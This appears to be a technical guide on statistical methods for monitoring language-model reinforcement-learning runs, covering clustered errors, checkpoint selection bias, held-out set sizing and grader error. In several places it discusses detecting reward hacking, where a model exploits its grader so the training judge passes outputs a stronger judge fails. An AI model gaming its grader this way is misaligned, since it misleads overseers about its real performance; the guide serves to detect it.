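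The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 repositories. Across 129 systems with published results, the median ρ was 0.034. For a set of 40 tasks, the standard deviation was 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks and 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, which made the second set about as precise as 26 random tasks. Picking repositories with equal probability also lowered the average score by three to four points compared with the full benchmark, and adding tasks from the same repositories would not remove this bias.

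### Estimating the loss in advance

A team can estimate ρ for sources from a pilot, using the same calculation as for rollouts with sources in place of prompts. Qiu ran pilots on templates made from 15 original questions and tested the predictions on templates made from 85 others. The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation with 10 templates would be √7.7 (about 2.8) times that with 100. The measured ratio was 3.5.

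The formula underpredicted the ratio because each 100-template draw took much of the pool, including 30 of the 40 templates at one difficulty level. Such draws overlap heavily, so they vary less than draws from an unlimited pool. Drawing t of T available sources without replacement multiplies the between-source part of the variance by 1 − t/T. With this correction, the formula predicted a ratio of 3.49, and the measured ratio was 3.52. The correction applies only when the target is the pass rate on the existing pool, not on the wider population.

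Small pilots were unreliable: predictions from six questions could be off by as much as 38%, while those from 15 to 24 questions were usually within about 16%. Old results can replace a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems predicted the typical effect for the others with a median error of about 1%.

Resampling whole sources from the evaluation itself requires no pilot, but this bootstrap fails when there are few sources. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with one, because resampling a single repository always returns that repository. Multiplying the usual standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), with ρ from the pilot, raised coverage on the concentrated sets to between 93% and 98%.

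The pilot and the evaluation must not share sources, but a shared source is easy to overlook. Qiu first split the templates separately within each difficulty level, although templates at different levels came from the same 100 original questions. Most of the pilot's questions therefore reappeared in the evaluation. Splitting by original question hardly changed the results for the ordinary pass rate. For the chance that at least one of 16 attempts passes, coverage with 10 templates fell from 80% to 76%, though part of that drop may have come from the new pilot's fewer distinct questions.

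### When a change is concentrated in a few sources

If a set has many sources, the team can calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow prompts in the same group to be correlated:

clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of deviations in the group)²)

A deviation is one prompt's score minus the overall average. Suppose 300 prompts form 30 groups of 10, and every prompt passes in 18 groups and fails in the other 12. The deviations add up to 10 × 0.4 = 4 in each passing group and −6 in each failing group. The formula gives √(18 × 16 + 12 × 36)/300, or 8.9 points, which is the standard error for 30 independent prompts. The ordinary formula gives 2.8 points.

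In evaluations of Anthropic models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Those questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 for RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage.

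To compare two checkpoints on the same prompts, the team analyses the difference between their scores on each prompt. Shared difficulty cancels, so the remaining correlation within groups depends on whether some groups changed more than others. Even a tiny correlation can matter when groups are large. Kotawala compared models adjacent in rank among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, whose 14 subjects average 859 questions each. The median ρ of the differences was 0.001, which produced a design effect of 1.88. Accounting for the grouping by subject raised the number of unresolved comparisons from four of nine to six.

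In the most extreme case, two models differed by 6.6 points, a gap that 432 independent questions could detect. But ρ was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5, so the 12,032 questions were equivalent to only about 380 independent ones. The test would need more subjects, because even unlimited questions in the same 14 subjects would be equivalent to only about 14/0.036, or 390, independent questions.

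This reasoning assumes that the target is a wider population of subjects. If the target is only these 14 subjects, in fixed proportions, differences between them add no uncertainty. Qiu shows the effect of this choice on MATH500, whose problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The usual 95% interval covered the true rate 58% of the time when each draw took all the problems from 12 combinations, and 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix. Kotawala's result also depends on how the questions are grouped. Five of the nine comparisons were unresolved when each subject was split in half, and all nine were when questions were grouped by difficulty.

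Reward hacking could easily produce a concentrated change, because a trick that works on one variant of a template will probably work on the others. If a 25-point drop on a fifth of the sources accounts for the whole five-point fall, as in the earlier example with programming prompts, the change has a between-source variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.01. Dividing this by 0.327, the variance of a single paired difference, gives a ρ of about 0.03.

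| Prompts per source | Shared prompts needed | Sources needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,028 | 1,028 |
| 10 | about 1,310 | 131 |
| 50 | about 2,570 | 52 |
| 100 | about 4,140 | 42 |

With fewer than about 32 sources, no number of prompts would give 80% power.

### Held-out prompts that resemble training prompts

Near-copies of training prompts in a held-out set cause a bias that a larger set does not reduce. Suppose a fifth of the held-out prompts closely resemble training prompts, and memorisation raises their pass rate from 65% to 75% while the rate on the rest falls from 65% to 60%. The overall rate is then 63%, so the team would measure a two-point fall when the fall on new prompts is five points. Detecting the smaller fall would take about six times as many prompts, and the team would still underestimate the fall on new prompts.

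Even a test set that looks large can overlap heavily with the training data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) examines a neural network that learns artificial languages from a few example strings. For one language, the million test samples contained only 10 distinct strings, and nearly 96% of the samples repeated two strings from the training data. A network that only memorised its training data would score well on this test. The paper also warns that counting identical strings understates the problem, because a network can benefit from shared fragments.

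Removing exact duplicate prompts is not enough. It is safer to label each prompt with its original source, such as a template, repository or passage, and assign whole sources to either training or the held-out set. The team should do this before generating variants or translations, while the sources are still easy to trace.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score

Measuring many checkpoints on one held-out set biases their scores only when the team uses the scores to decide something, such as which checkpoint to keep. As with the peak scores discussed earlier, the highest score is probably partly due to luck, an effect known as the winner's curse.

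Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 60%, and the team measures each on 300 different prompts. The standard error is 2.8 points. The highest of 20 independent normal measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, or 5.3 points, so the highest measured pass rate would be about 65%. If the true pass rate had fallen from 65% to 60% before these checkpoints, selecting the best score would hide the whole fall.

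The bias is smaller when all the checkpoints use the same prompts, because an easy set raises every score equally and doesn't affect which one is highest. If the scores have a paired correlation of r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to 4.4 points when r is 0.3. Real differences between the checkpoints also reduce it. If the measurements are independent and the true rates have a standard deviation of two points, the top checkpoint would score 6.5 points above average, but its true rate would be only about 2.2 points above average.

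*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied the effect in models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set. The main study used two Qwen2.5 models on tasks such as sorting questions by type and solving mathematics problems. Each run used the same selection set in every round, and Hu and Tang measured accuracy independently on 600 other items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

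GEPA, a more established optimiser that improves a program's instructions, had the same problem. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation items and a starting program that already worked well. The reported improvements were 25 points on two tasks, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

The overstatement tends to be smaller on public leaderboards, where the sets are larger. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points for the top model on 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it was 0.9 points, but seven of the 13 record-breaking improvements in 2025 were smaller than that. They tested their correction by ranking models on half the tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

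Xu and colleagues also give a rule for choosing the size of a set, based on the overstatement shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. For 20 equally good checkpoints with a 60% pass rate, keeping the overstatement below one point takes about 8,400 prompts, or 5,900 if r is 0.3. Selecting with a smaller set and then measuring the chosen checkpoint again on prompts not used to select it is usually more efficient.

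The same bias affects the choice of a grader. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that choosing a model's text-labelling prompt by its agreement with human labels inflates the measured agreement on those same labels. A team that tries several grading prompts or thresholds should therefore set aside some human-labelled outputs for a final check.

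### How much harm reuse has done

In theory, reuse could do far more damage than a single choice among 20 checkpoints, because each decision can depend on all the earlier scores. Large benchmarks have still held up quite well after years of reuse. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks and found that models ranked in almost exactly the same order as on the originals. In a photo competition reanalysed in *The Ladder* (2015), participants made 1,785 valid submissions and received feedback based on 3,600 test images. The leading entries scored similarly on another 8,400 images that were not used for feedback.

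Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, tested the practice by training 36,000 models. In each run they tried 30 training configurations and compared choosing the best by its test score with choosing it by a separate validation score. Choosing by test score inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but in 20 of the 24 cases they report in detail, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Model rankings hardly changed. This is reassuring for ranking models tuned the same way, but less so for monitoring, because the bias is always upward and averaging more runs does not remove it.

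AI agents have also reused validation sets without much overfitting. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude-based agents improve models on eight datasets, including one for training a reward model. The agents ran for up to several hundred iterations, and their validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden data. They did just as well when the only feedback was whether each new model had beaten the previous best. Overfitting appeared when the researchers gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score was then more than 10% better than the hidden score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

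Set size may explain why these results seem to conflict with Hu and Tang's. Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000 items, while Hu and Tang's selection sets had 16 to 256. A typical held-out set of a few hundred prompts is much closer in size to Hu and Tang's. Bertran and colleagues prove an error bound for their one-bit feedback that holds for 50 submissions and up to seven improvements. With 5,000 items, the bound is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 300, the same formula gives about 10 and 19 points, which is too wide to rule out serious overfitting.

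Detailed feedback adds to the risk. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies benchmarks that report several criteria, as a grader with a rubric might. In the worst case, the test set size needed for k submissions grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria is proportional to log k. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks using thousands of artificial submissions. The attack produced a false winner 95% of the time when the feedback covered separate tasks, compared with 49% when it covered only the overall score. Ordinary training is much less adversarial than this attack, and they leave open how often the problem occurs there.

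### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that limits what an analyst can learn about a held-out set. For each score the analyst requests, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the score on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, it returns the training score.
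3. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Most answers show only that the two scores are close, so the analyst has little chance to adapt to the held-out items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the requests involve overfitting.

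However, the guarantee is impractical for a typical held-out set. With the constants in their theorem, getting 20 answers accurate to within five points with 95% confidence would require about 4.5 million held-out prompts, even with the smallest budget. The algorithm may work with far fewer prompts in practice, because they chose simple constants over the tightest possible ones and the proof covers any way of choosing the requests, but the theorem would not guarantee that accuracy for a team with 300 prompts.

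A related method, the Ladder, reveals a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. It is simpler, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it has a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the held-out set is small.

### Rotating, splitting or sealing the set

A team with a few hundred or a few thousand prompts can protect itself more simply by controlling which prompts influence its decisions.

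A team could rotate the set, using new prompts at every check, so that decisions based on old prompts can't bias the next score. But rotation loses the benefits of pairing, so the running example needs 1,468 prompts per check instead of 1,028 shared ones, or 29,360 prompts over twenty checks. Rotation also doesn't remove the winner's curse. Choosing the highest of 20 scores still favours scores that were high by luck, and using different prompts makes the errors independent and the overstatement larger. Hu and Tang tried drawing a new selection set in every round and saw no increase in the final improvement, though they tested this in only one setting with three runs.

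Splitting means choosing a checkpoint on one part of the set and reporting its pass rate on the other. If the team splits 300 prompts in half, the reported rate no longer has a selection bias, but its standard error rises from 2.8 to 4.0 points and the choice of checkpoint is less reliable. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss of precision by splitting the set many times and averaging the results. The method requires that the shortlist be final before the splitting starts and that the prompts played no part in creating it. It estimates the selection procedure's average performance, whereas a team about to release one checkpoint usually wants that checkpoint's pass rate.

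The third option is to seal a set before training and use it only after the team has chosen a checkpoint. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), competitions on the data-science site Kaggle work this way: a public leaderboard provides feedback, and a private one stays hidden until the end. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 sealed items removed the average bias from the reported improvement and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large for the running example.

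A sealed set therefore needs as many prompts as any other set used to detect the same change. *MS MARCO* (2021), which describes a search-engine benchmark, compares a public leaderboard with 5,793 queries to a private one with 45. The top public entry ranked third or fourth on average in the private set, but rankings based on only 45 queries varied so much that the drop could easily have been noise.

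In the running example, a sealed set of 258 prompts with 8 rollouts each would give 80% power if the prompts are independent. Running both the baseline and the chosen checkpoint on it takes 4,128 rollouts, a tenth as many as 20 checks on a working set of the same size. The sealed set can't provide an early warning, so the team still needs the working set during training. If the team chooses a different checkpoint after seeing the sealed result, the sealed set has become part of the selection, and the next final check needs new prompts.

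## Comparing the training-side rate with the held-out rate

To look for overfitting or an exploited grader, a team can compare the training-side rate with the held-out rate at the same point in training. In this example, the training-side rate stays at 65% while the held-out rate falls to 60%. The two sides usually have different numbers of prompts and rollouts, so the earlier formula for two equal groups does not apply.

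### The variance of the gap

Let T stand for the training side and H for the held-out side. If the two sides use different prompts, their variances add:

Var(gap) = pT(1 − pT)[1 + (KT − 1)ρT]/(nT × KT) + pH(1 − pH)[1 + (KH − 1)ρH]/(nH × KH)

Medical statisticians face the same problem when patients in only one arm of a trial attend group therapy. The formula in *Design and analysis of trials with a partially nested design* applies the design effect only to the arm with groups. A held-out set with one rollout per prompt is like the arm without groups, since its design effect is 1.

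Suppose each training step uses 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and ρ is 0.4. The standard error is 4.1 points for one step's pass rate and 2.8 points for the pass rate on 300 held-out prompts with one rollout each. The standard error of the gap is then 5.0 points, so the smallest gap the team can detect with 80% power is 14 points.

Using ten times as many held-out prompts would lower that only to 11.8 points, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 11.5, because the noise from the training step would remain. Keeping the 300 prompts and averaging ten training steps would lower it to 8.7. The less precise rate limits how precise the comparison can be, so a team should work out which rate that is before collecting more data.

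### Welch's test

The best-known test for comparing two averages, Student's t-test, assumes that both groups have the same variance and combines their data to estimate it. Welch's test estimates each variance separately. The team first averages each prompt's rollouts, then calculates

t = (training-side rate − held-out rate)/√(A + B)

Here A is the variance of the training prompts' averages divided by the number of training prompts, and B is the same quantity for the held-out prompts. The threshold comes from a t distribution with

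degrees of freedom = (A + B)²/[A²/(nT − 1) + B²/(nH − 1)]

With hundreds of prompts on each side, the threshold is almost exactly the usual 1.96. If nearly all the variance comes from one training step with 64 prompts, there are about 63 degrees of freedom and the threshold is 2.00.

Pooling the variances does little harm when both sides have the same number of prompts, because the pooled and unpooled tests then give the same standard error. The standard errors differ when both the number of prompts and the variances differ. When ρ is 0.4, an average of 8 rollouts has less than half the variance of a single mark. If a team compares ten training steps (640 prompts in total, with 8 rollouts each) with 300 single-rollout held-out prompts, the pooled estimate gives too much weight to the training side's lower variance. The standard error is then too small, and the false-alarm rate rises from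 5% to about 8.5%. With twenty steps and only 100 held-out prompts, it is about 15%.

The pooled standard error can also be too large, as it is when a team compares one training step with 1,600 single-rollout held-out prompts. The false-alarm rate then drops to about 0.6%, and the test loses power.

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, recommend using Welch's test every time. They found that it loses little when the variances are equal, and that testing for equal variances first often leads to the wrong choice. *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"* (2025) describes simulations that support the opposite view, in which Welch's test gave too many false positives when the data were skewed and the group sizes differed.

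Both conditions can occur with pass rates. A single mark is mildly skewed at a pass rate of 65% (skewness about −0.6) and strongly skewed at 95% (about −4.1). Averaging over hundreds of prompts removes most of the skew at 65%, so Welch's test is a sensible default for the running example. For a small set with a pass rate near 100%, the Bayesian comparison described earlier is safer.

As before, the team must not count rollouts as independent observations. With ten training steps and 1,600 held-out prompts, doing so would raise the false-alarm rate to about 13%. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* reports simulations in which the rate was inflated even when ρ was small.

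### Sizing the held-out set when the training side is fixed

The training run determines how many training rollouts there are, so the team can choose only the held-out size. To detect a target gap with 80% power, the gap's total variance must be no more than (target/2.80)². Subtracting the training side's share leaves the variance that the held-out side can have:

n = held-out variance per prompt / [(target/2.80)² − variance of the training-side average]

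With one rollout per prompt, the numerator is pH(1 − pH), which is 0.24 at a pass rate of 60%. With K rollouts per prompt, it is pH(1 − pH)[1 + (K − 1)ρ]/K.

For a five-point gap, the total variance can be at most 0.000319. One training step alone has a variance of 0.001688, more than five times that limit, so no held-out set is large enough. Averaging independent steps divides the training-side variance by the number of steps.

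| Training steps averaged | Standard error of the training-side rate | Held-out prompts, one rollout each | Held-out prompts, 8 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 1.8 points | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 1.7 points | 6,469 | 3,073 |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 1,604 | 762 |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 1,026 | 487 |
| 40 | 0.6 points | 869 | 413 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 754 | 358 |

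Averaging the training-side rate over ten steps instead of six cuts the required held-out set size by three quarters, but averaging over forty instead of twenty cuts it by only about 15%. A longer average also lags further behind the current model, which is what the held-out check measures. A twenty-step average lags by about ten steps, so if the pass rate is rising by 0.2 points per step, the lag alone makes the training-side rate about two points too low.

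The table assumes that every step uses different prompts and that the steps' random errors are unrelated. Correlation between steps would raise the requirement.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps needed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 512 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each. At a ρ of 0.4, one such batch has a standard error of 1.4 points, and a team could detect a five-point gap by comparing it with about 1,930 held-out prompts with one rollout each.

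*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* (Shieh, 2016) uses the same subtraction to plan studies that try to show two averages are nearly equal. In one example, the size of one group is fixed at 210. The approximate formula gives 54 for the other group and an exact search gives 55, so the approximation is good enough for the much larger sample sizes here.

### Dividing a budget between two graders

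Training-side marks are free only when the team uses ones that training has already produced. If the team has to pay for marks on both sides, it can save money by collecting more on the side where they are cheaper.

Let σ² be the variance of one mark and c its cost. One more mark on a side that already has n reduces the variance of the gap by about σ²/n². In the cheapest design, the last unit of money spent on each side buys the same reduction. If it did not, the team could move money to the side with the better return. Setting σ²/(c × n²) equal for the two sides gives

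nT/nH = (σT/σH) × √(cH/cT)

The number of marks on each side should therefore be proportional to the standard deviation divided by the square root of the cost.

Yang and colleagues say their stronger judge costs 20 times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Suppose a team collects a separate set of responses for each judge, with pass rates of 65% and 60% and one rollout per prompt, and counts only the cost of grading. The cheapest design uses 3,995 grades from the training judge and 918 from the stronger one, which together cost as much as about 22,400 training-judge grades. Using 1,468 grades from each judge would cost as much as about 30,800.

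Because of the square root, the split is less lopsided than the prices. The cost of generating responses makes the split even more balanced. If generating a response costs as much as nine cheap marks, the two kinds of observation cost as much as 10 and 29 cheap marks, and the best ratio falls from about 4.4 to 1.7.

Jan and Shieh (2019), in *Optimal contrast analysis with heterogeneous variances and budget concerns*, note that this rule is only approximately optimal, because it treats the variances as known and ignores rounding to whole numbers. In their example, a trial of an online programme for depression, an exact search reduced the number of participants from 419 to 418 and the cost from 23,410 to 23,310. For a team with thousands of prompts, the improvement from an exact search would be too small to justify the effort.

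### Why the change in the gap is more useful than the gap

A significant gap between the training-side and held-out rates doesn't show that training caused it. The held-out prompts may be harder, or the held-out grader may be stricter. Before any reinforcement learning, Mahmoud and colleagues had several candidate graders mark the starting model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. The weak grader credited 15.4 percentage points more of the science criteria than the majority vote of the three-judge panel did, and 3.5 points more of the medical criteria. A team that treated a five-point gap as evidence of hacking would have flagged the science model before training began.

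Yang and colleagues avoid this mistake by interpreting only how the two scores diverge during training, not the size of the gap. They argue that a constant bias shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so it cannot make one judge's score fall while the other's rises. They acknowledge that a held-out judge whose errors change with the model's style could still produce that pattern.

The quantity to test is therefore the gap now minus the gap at a baseline, such as the start of training. It has four sources of noise:

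Var(change in gap) = Var(T now) + Var(H now) + Var(T at baseline) + Var(H at baseline)

Statisticians call a weighted combination of averages like this a contrast. Jan and Shieh give a version of Welch's test for contrasts, which allows each of the four averages to have its own variance and sample size.

Suppose both rates start at 65% and only the held-out rate falls to 60%. With four separate groups of prompts and one rollout per prompt, the team needs 2,897 prompts per group, or about 11,600 in total. That is about four times the 2,936 needed to test a single five-point gap.

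Existing training rollouts don't fully solve the problem. With ten steps of 64 prompts at the baseline and another ten later, the training side alone has a variance of 0.000338, above the limit of 0.000319. With twenty steps at each end, the team would need 2,187 held-out prompts with one rollout each, even if it reused the same prompts for both measurements with a paired correlation of 0.3. With 8 rollouts each, it would need 547 prompts.

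A team that only wants to know whether the held-out rate has fallen should test that rate directly, which takes 1,028 shared prompts with one rollout each. The change in the gap between the two rates is useful when both are moving. If the training-side rate rises by ten points and the held-out rate by five, a test of the held-out rate alone would show the improvement but not the five-point change in the gap.

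The team measures the baseline gap only once, so it can do so more precisely than at later checks. If it knew the baseline gap exactly, the required sample size would return to that for a single gap. But every later comparison uses the same baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts them all in the same direction. If the baseline gap came out three points too low by chance, an unchanged gap would appear to have widened by three points at every later check.

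### Grading the same responses with both graders

When a team compares two graders by having them mark the same responses, the only noise left comes from responses on which the graders disagree. If they disagree on a share s of responses and their pass rates differ by d, the number of responses needed is

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (s − d²)/d²

The paired formula applies here too, with two graders in place of two checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison gives realistic values for s. The stronger of their two training graders disagreed with the panel on about 8% of criteria, and the weaker on 17% in medicine and 24% in science. The table applies those shares to whole responses, with pass rates of 65% and 60% and one response per prompt.

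| Design | Responses for each grader |
|---|---|
| Separate responses | 1,468 |
| Same responses, graders disagree on 24% | 746 |
| Same responses, graders disagree on 17% | 526 |
| Same responses, graders disagree on 8% | 244 |

Sharing responses also reduces the cost of using an expensive grader. At the prices Yang and colleagues report, having both judges mark 526 responses costs about as much as 11,000 marks from the cheap judge. That is half the cost of the best design with separate responses, even before counting the cost of generating responses.

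Having both graders mark the same responses reduces variance less when they disagree often. At step 600 of Yang and colleagues' science run without their countermeasure, the training judge passed 43.4% of criteria that the stronger judge failed, and the reverse happened for only 0.1%. By the formula above, marking the same responses would reduce the variance of that gap by only about 28%, though a gap that large is easy to detect anyway. Because criteria for the same response are related, a team using this method should average the differences within each prompt before calculating a standard error.

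Having both graders score the same responses can reduce the required sample much more when the team is measuring the change in the gap. Suppose the graders disagree on 8% of responses at the baseline, equally in both directions, and on 13% at a later check, when the gap is five points. The team needs 652 responses at each check, compared with 2,897 in each of four separate groups, one per grader at each check.

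To detect overfitting, the team still has to compare training prompts with held-out ones.

### Differences that more data will not remove

The formulas account for random noise, but a training batch can also differ systematically from a held-out set. Collecting more prompts doesn't remove the gap these differences produce.

The simplest is a change in the mix of prompts, such as the removal of easy prompts described earlier. The team can correct for a change in the mix of subjects by calculating a rate for each subject and averaging the rates with fixed weights. This works only for differences the team has labelled, so an unnoticed shift towards harder mathematics would still look like a decline.

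#### Filtered batches

DAPO discards prompts whose rollouts all pass or all fail, since they contribute nothing to the update, and samples replacements until every prompt in the batch has mixed results. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this method for biasing training towards prompts of medium difficulty. The filtering also biases the measured pass rate. In the invented log used earlier to estimate ρ, removing the 35 all-pass and all-fail prompts lowers the pass rate from 65% to 55%.

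The filter also changes the pass rates of the prompts it keeps. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of giving mixed results in 8 rollouts. When it does, at least one rollout must have passed, so its average pass rate in the filtered batch is about 15%. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) shows that the filter also distorts the training weights. On prompts with a pass rate below 50%, it strengthens the push away from wrong answers more than the push towards right ones.

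This offset varies with the pass rate, so it does not cancel out of the change in the gap. If the prompts' chances of passing follow a beta distribution with a ρ of 0.4, a fall from 65% to 60% across all prompts appears in the filtered batch as a fall from 56.5% to 54.4%, so most of the change disappears. Improvements shrink in the same way, because a prompt leaves the batch once the model solves it every time. In DAPO's training run without the filter, the share of prompts that the model always solved kept rising.

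The remedy is to record the grader's marks before filtering. The grader has already produced them, and there may be many. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a paper on a model for school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times as many samples to fill each filtered batch.

#### Sampling settings and rewards

Lowering the temperature can raise a pass rate without any change to the model, as Miller's example showed, and other sampling settings can have similar effects. DAPO's evaluations used a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.7, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. If training rollouts don't have this limit, part of the gap between the training-side and held-out rates comes from the difference in settings.

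A graph of the average reward may not show the pass rate. DAPO gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a pass rate of 65% corresponds to an average reward of 0.30, and a five-point fall in the pass rate lowers the average by 0.10. DAPO also subtracts a penalty for very long answers, so the average reward can fall as answers get longer, even if just as many are correct. The team should therefore compare the grader's marks rather than the average reward.

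#### Rollouts from older versions of the model

Many training systems save time by generating rollouts while the model is being updated. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that one batch can then contain rollouts from several earlier versions of the model. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that limits how many versions behind the current model a rollout can be. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the delay into updates made while the model is writing a response and updates made while the finished response waits for the trainer.

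Systems that alternate between generating and training can have a milder version of the problem. DAPO makes 16 updates from each set of rollouts, so the last update uses responses from a model that is 15 updates old. Confucius3-Math saves unused rollouts from one batch for the next.

Suppose the pass rate is rising by half a point per step and the average rollout is four steps old. The training-side rate is then two points lower than it would be for the current model. When the improvement stops, the training-side rate catches up and its gap over the held-out rate widens by two points, as it might if the model had begun to exploit its grader. To avoid this, the team can record which version produced each rollout and compare each version's training-side rate with a held-out check of the same version.

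A team that can't correct for all these differences can run the current checkpoint on a fresh random sample of training prompts, with the same settings as the held-out set and no filter. This requires new rollouts instead of reusing those from training. With 8 rollouts per prompt and a ρ of 0.4, detecting a five-point gap would take 698 prompts on each side, which means 5,584 extra rollouts on the training prompts.

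## Errors made by the grader

The calculations so far show how precisely a team can estimate the share of outputs that a grader passes. Usually the team cares about the share that deserve to pass, which a grader that makes mistakes doesn't measure directly. Some mistakes only make a change harder to detect, and the team can make up for them by using more prompts. Others can hide a change or create a false one, no matter how many prompts the team uses.

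### How constant errors shrink a change

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass-or-fail grader. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the grader passes θ × sensitivity good outputs and (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the sum as

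observed rate = J × θ + (1 − specificity), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, also called Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. If the grader's error rates stay constant, the last term cancels when the team subtracts one checkpoint's pass rate from the other's, so the measured change is J times the true change.

Suppose the true pass rate falls from 65% to 60%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, so J is 0.75. At the earlier checkpoint, 100 outputs include 65 good ones, of which about 62 pass, and 35 bad ones, of which 7 pass. The observed rate is 68.75%. At the later checkpoint it is 65%, so the observed fall is 3.75 points rather than five. Detecting it with 80% power takes 2,469 prompts per checkpoint instead of 1,468. With only 1,468, power would be about 58%.

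| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Measured fall | Prompts per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 5 points | 1,468 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 4 points | 2,351 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.75 | 3.75 points | 2,469 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.75 | 3.75 points | 2,783 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.60 | 3 points | 3,823 |
| 65% | 65% | 0.30 | 1.5 points | 17,340 |

The number of prompts needed grows roughly as 1/J². The two graders with a J of 0.75 need different numbers of prompts because the stricter one produces pass rates nearer 50%, where individual marks vary most.

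### Getting J from published error figures

Papers often report a grader's errors in a form that does not give J directly. Mahmoud and colleagues list each candidate grader's agreement with their panel, its false positives and its false negatives. For their weak grader on medical criteria, these are 82.9%, 10.3% and 6.8%. The three figures add up to 100% in every row, so the errors are shares of all judgments, but specificity requires false positives as a share of the bad cases only.

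The conversion depends on the base rate, θ, which here is the share of criteria that the panel considers met:

sensitivity = 1 − false negatives/θ

specificity = 1 − false positives/(1 − θ)

The table of errors does not include θ. Mahmoud and colleagues report that an untrained model's responses met 28% of the criteria that required something to be present, and those criteria carried 90% of the weight, so 30% is a reasonable guess for θ. The last two columns below use θ = 30% and θ = 50%.

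| Grader and field | J if shares are mistaken for rates | J if θ is 30% | J if θ is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Weak, science | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Strong, medical | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Strong, science | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A team that assumed J was 0.83 when it was really 0.63 would collect a little over half the outputs it needed. The mistake is easy to make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, defines error rates as shares of the good or bad outputs but repeats the 10.3% and 6.8% without converting them to match.

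These values of J also assume that the panel's marks are correct, but its members did not always agree with medical experts. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with the experts' marks, the panel's members scored 80 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. The weak grader scored 76.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the earlier equation for the true rate:

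θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/J

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns 68.75% back into 65%. It does not restore the lost power, because dividing by J increases the difference and its standard error by the same factor. The team therefore still needs 2,469 prompts per checkpoint.

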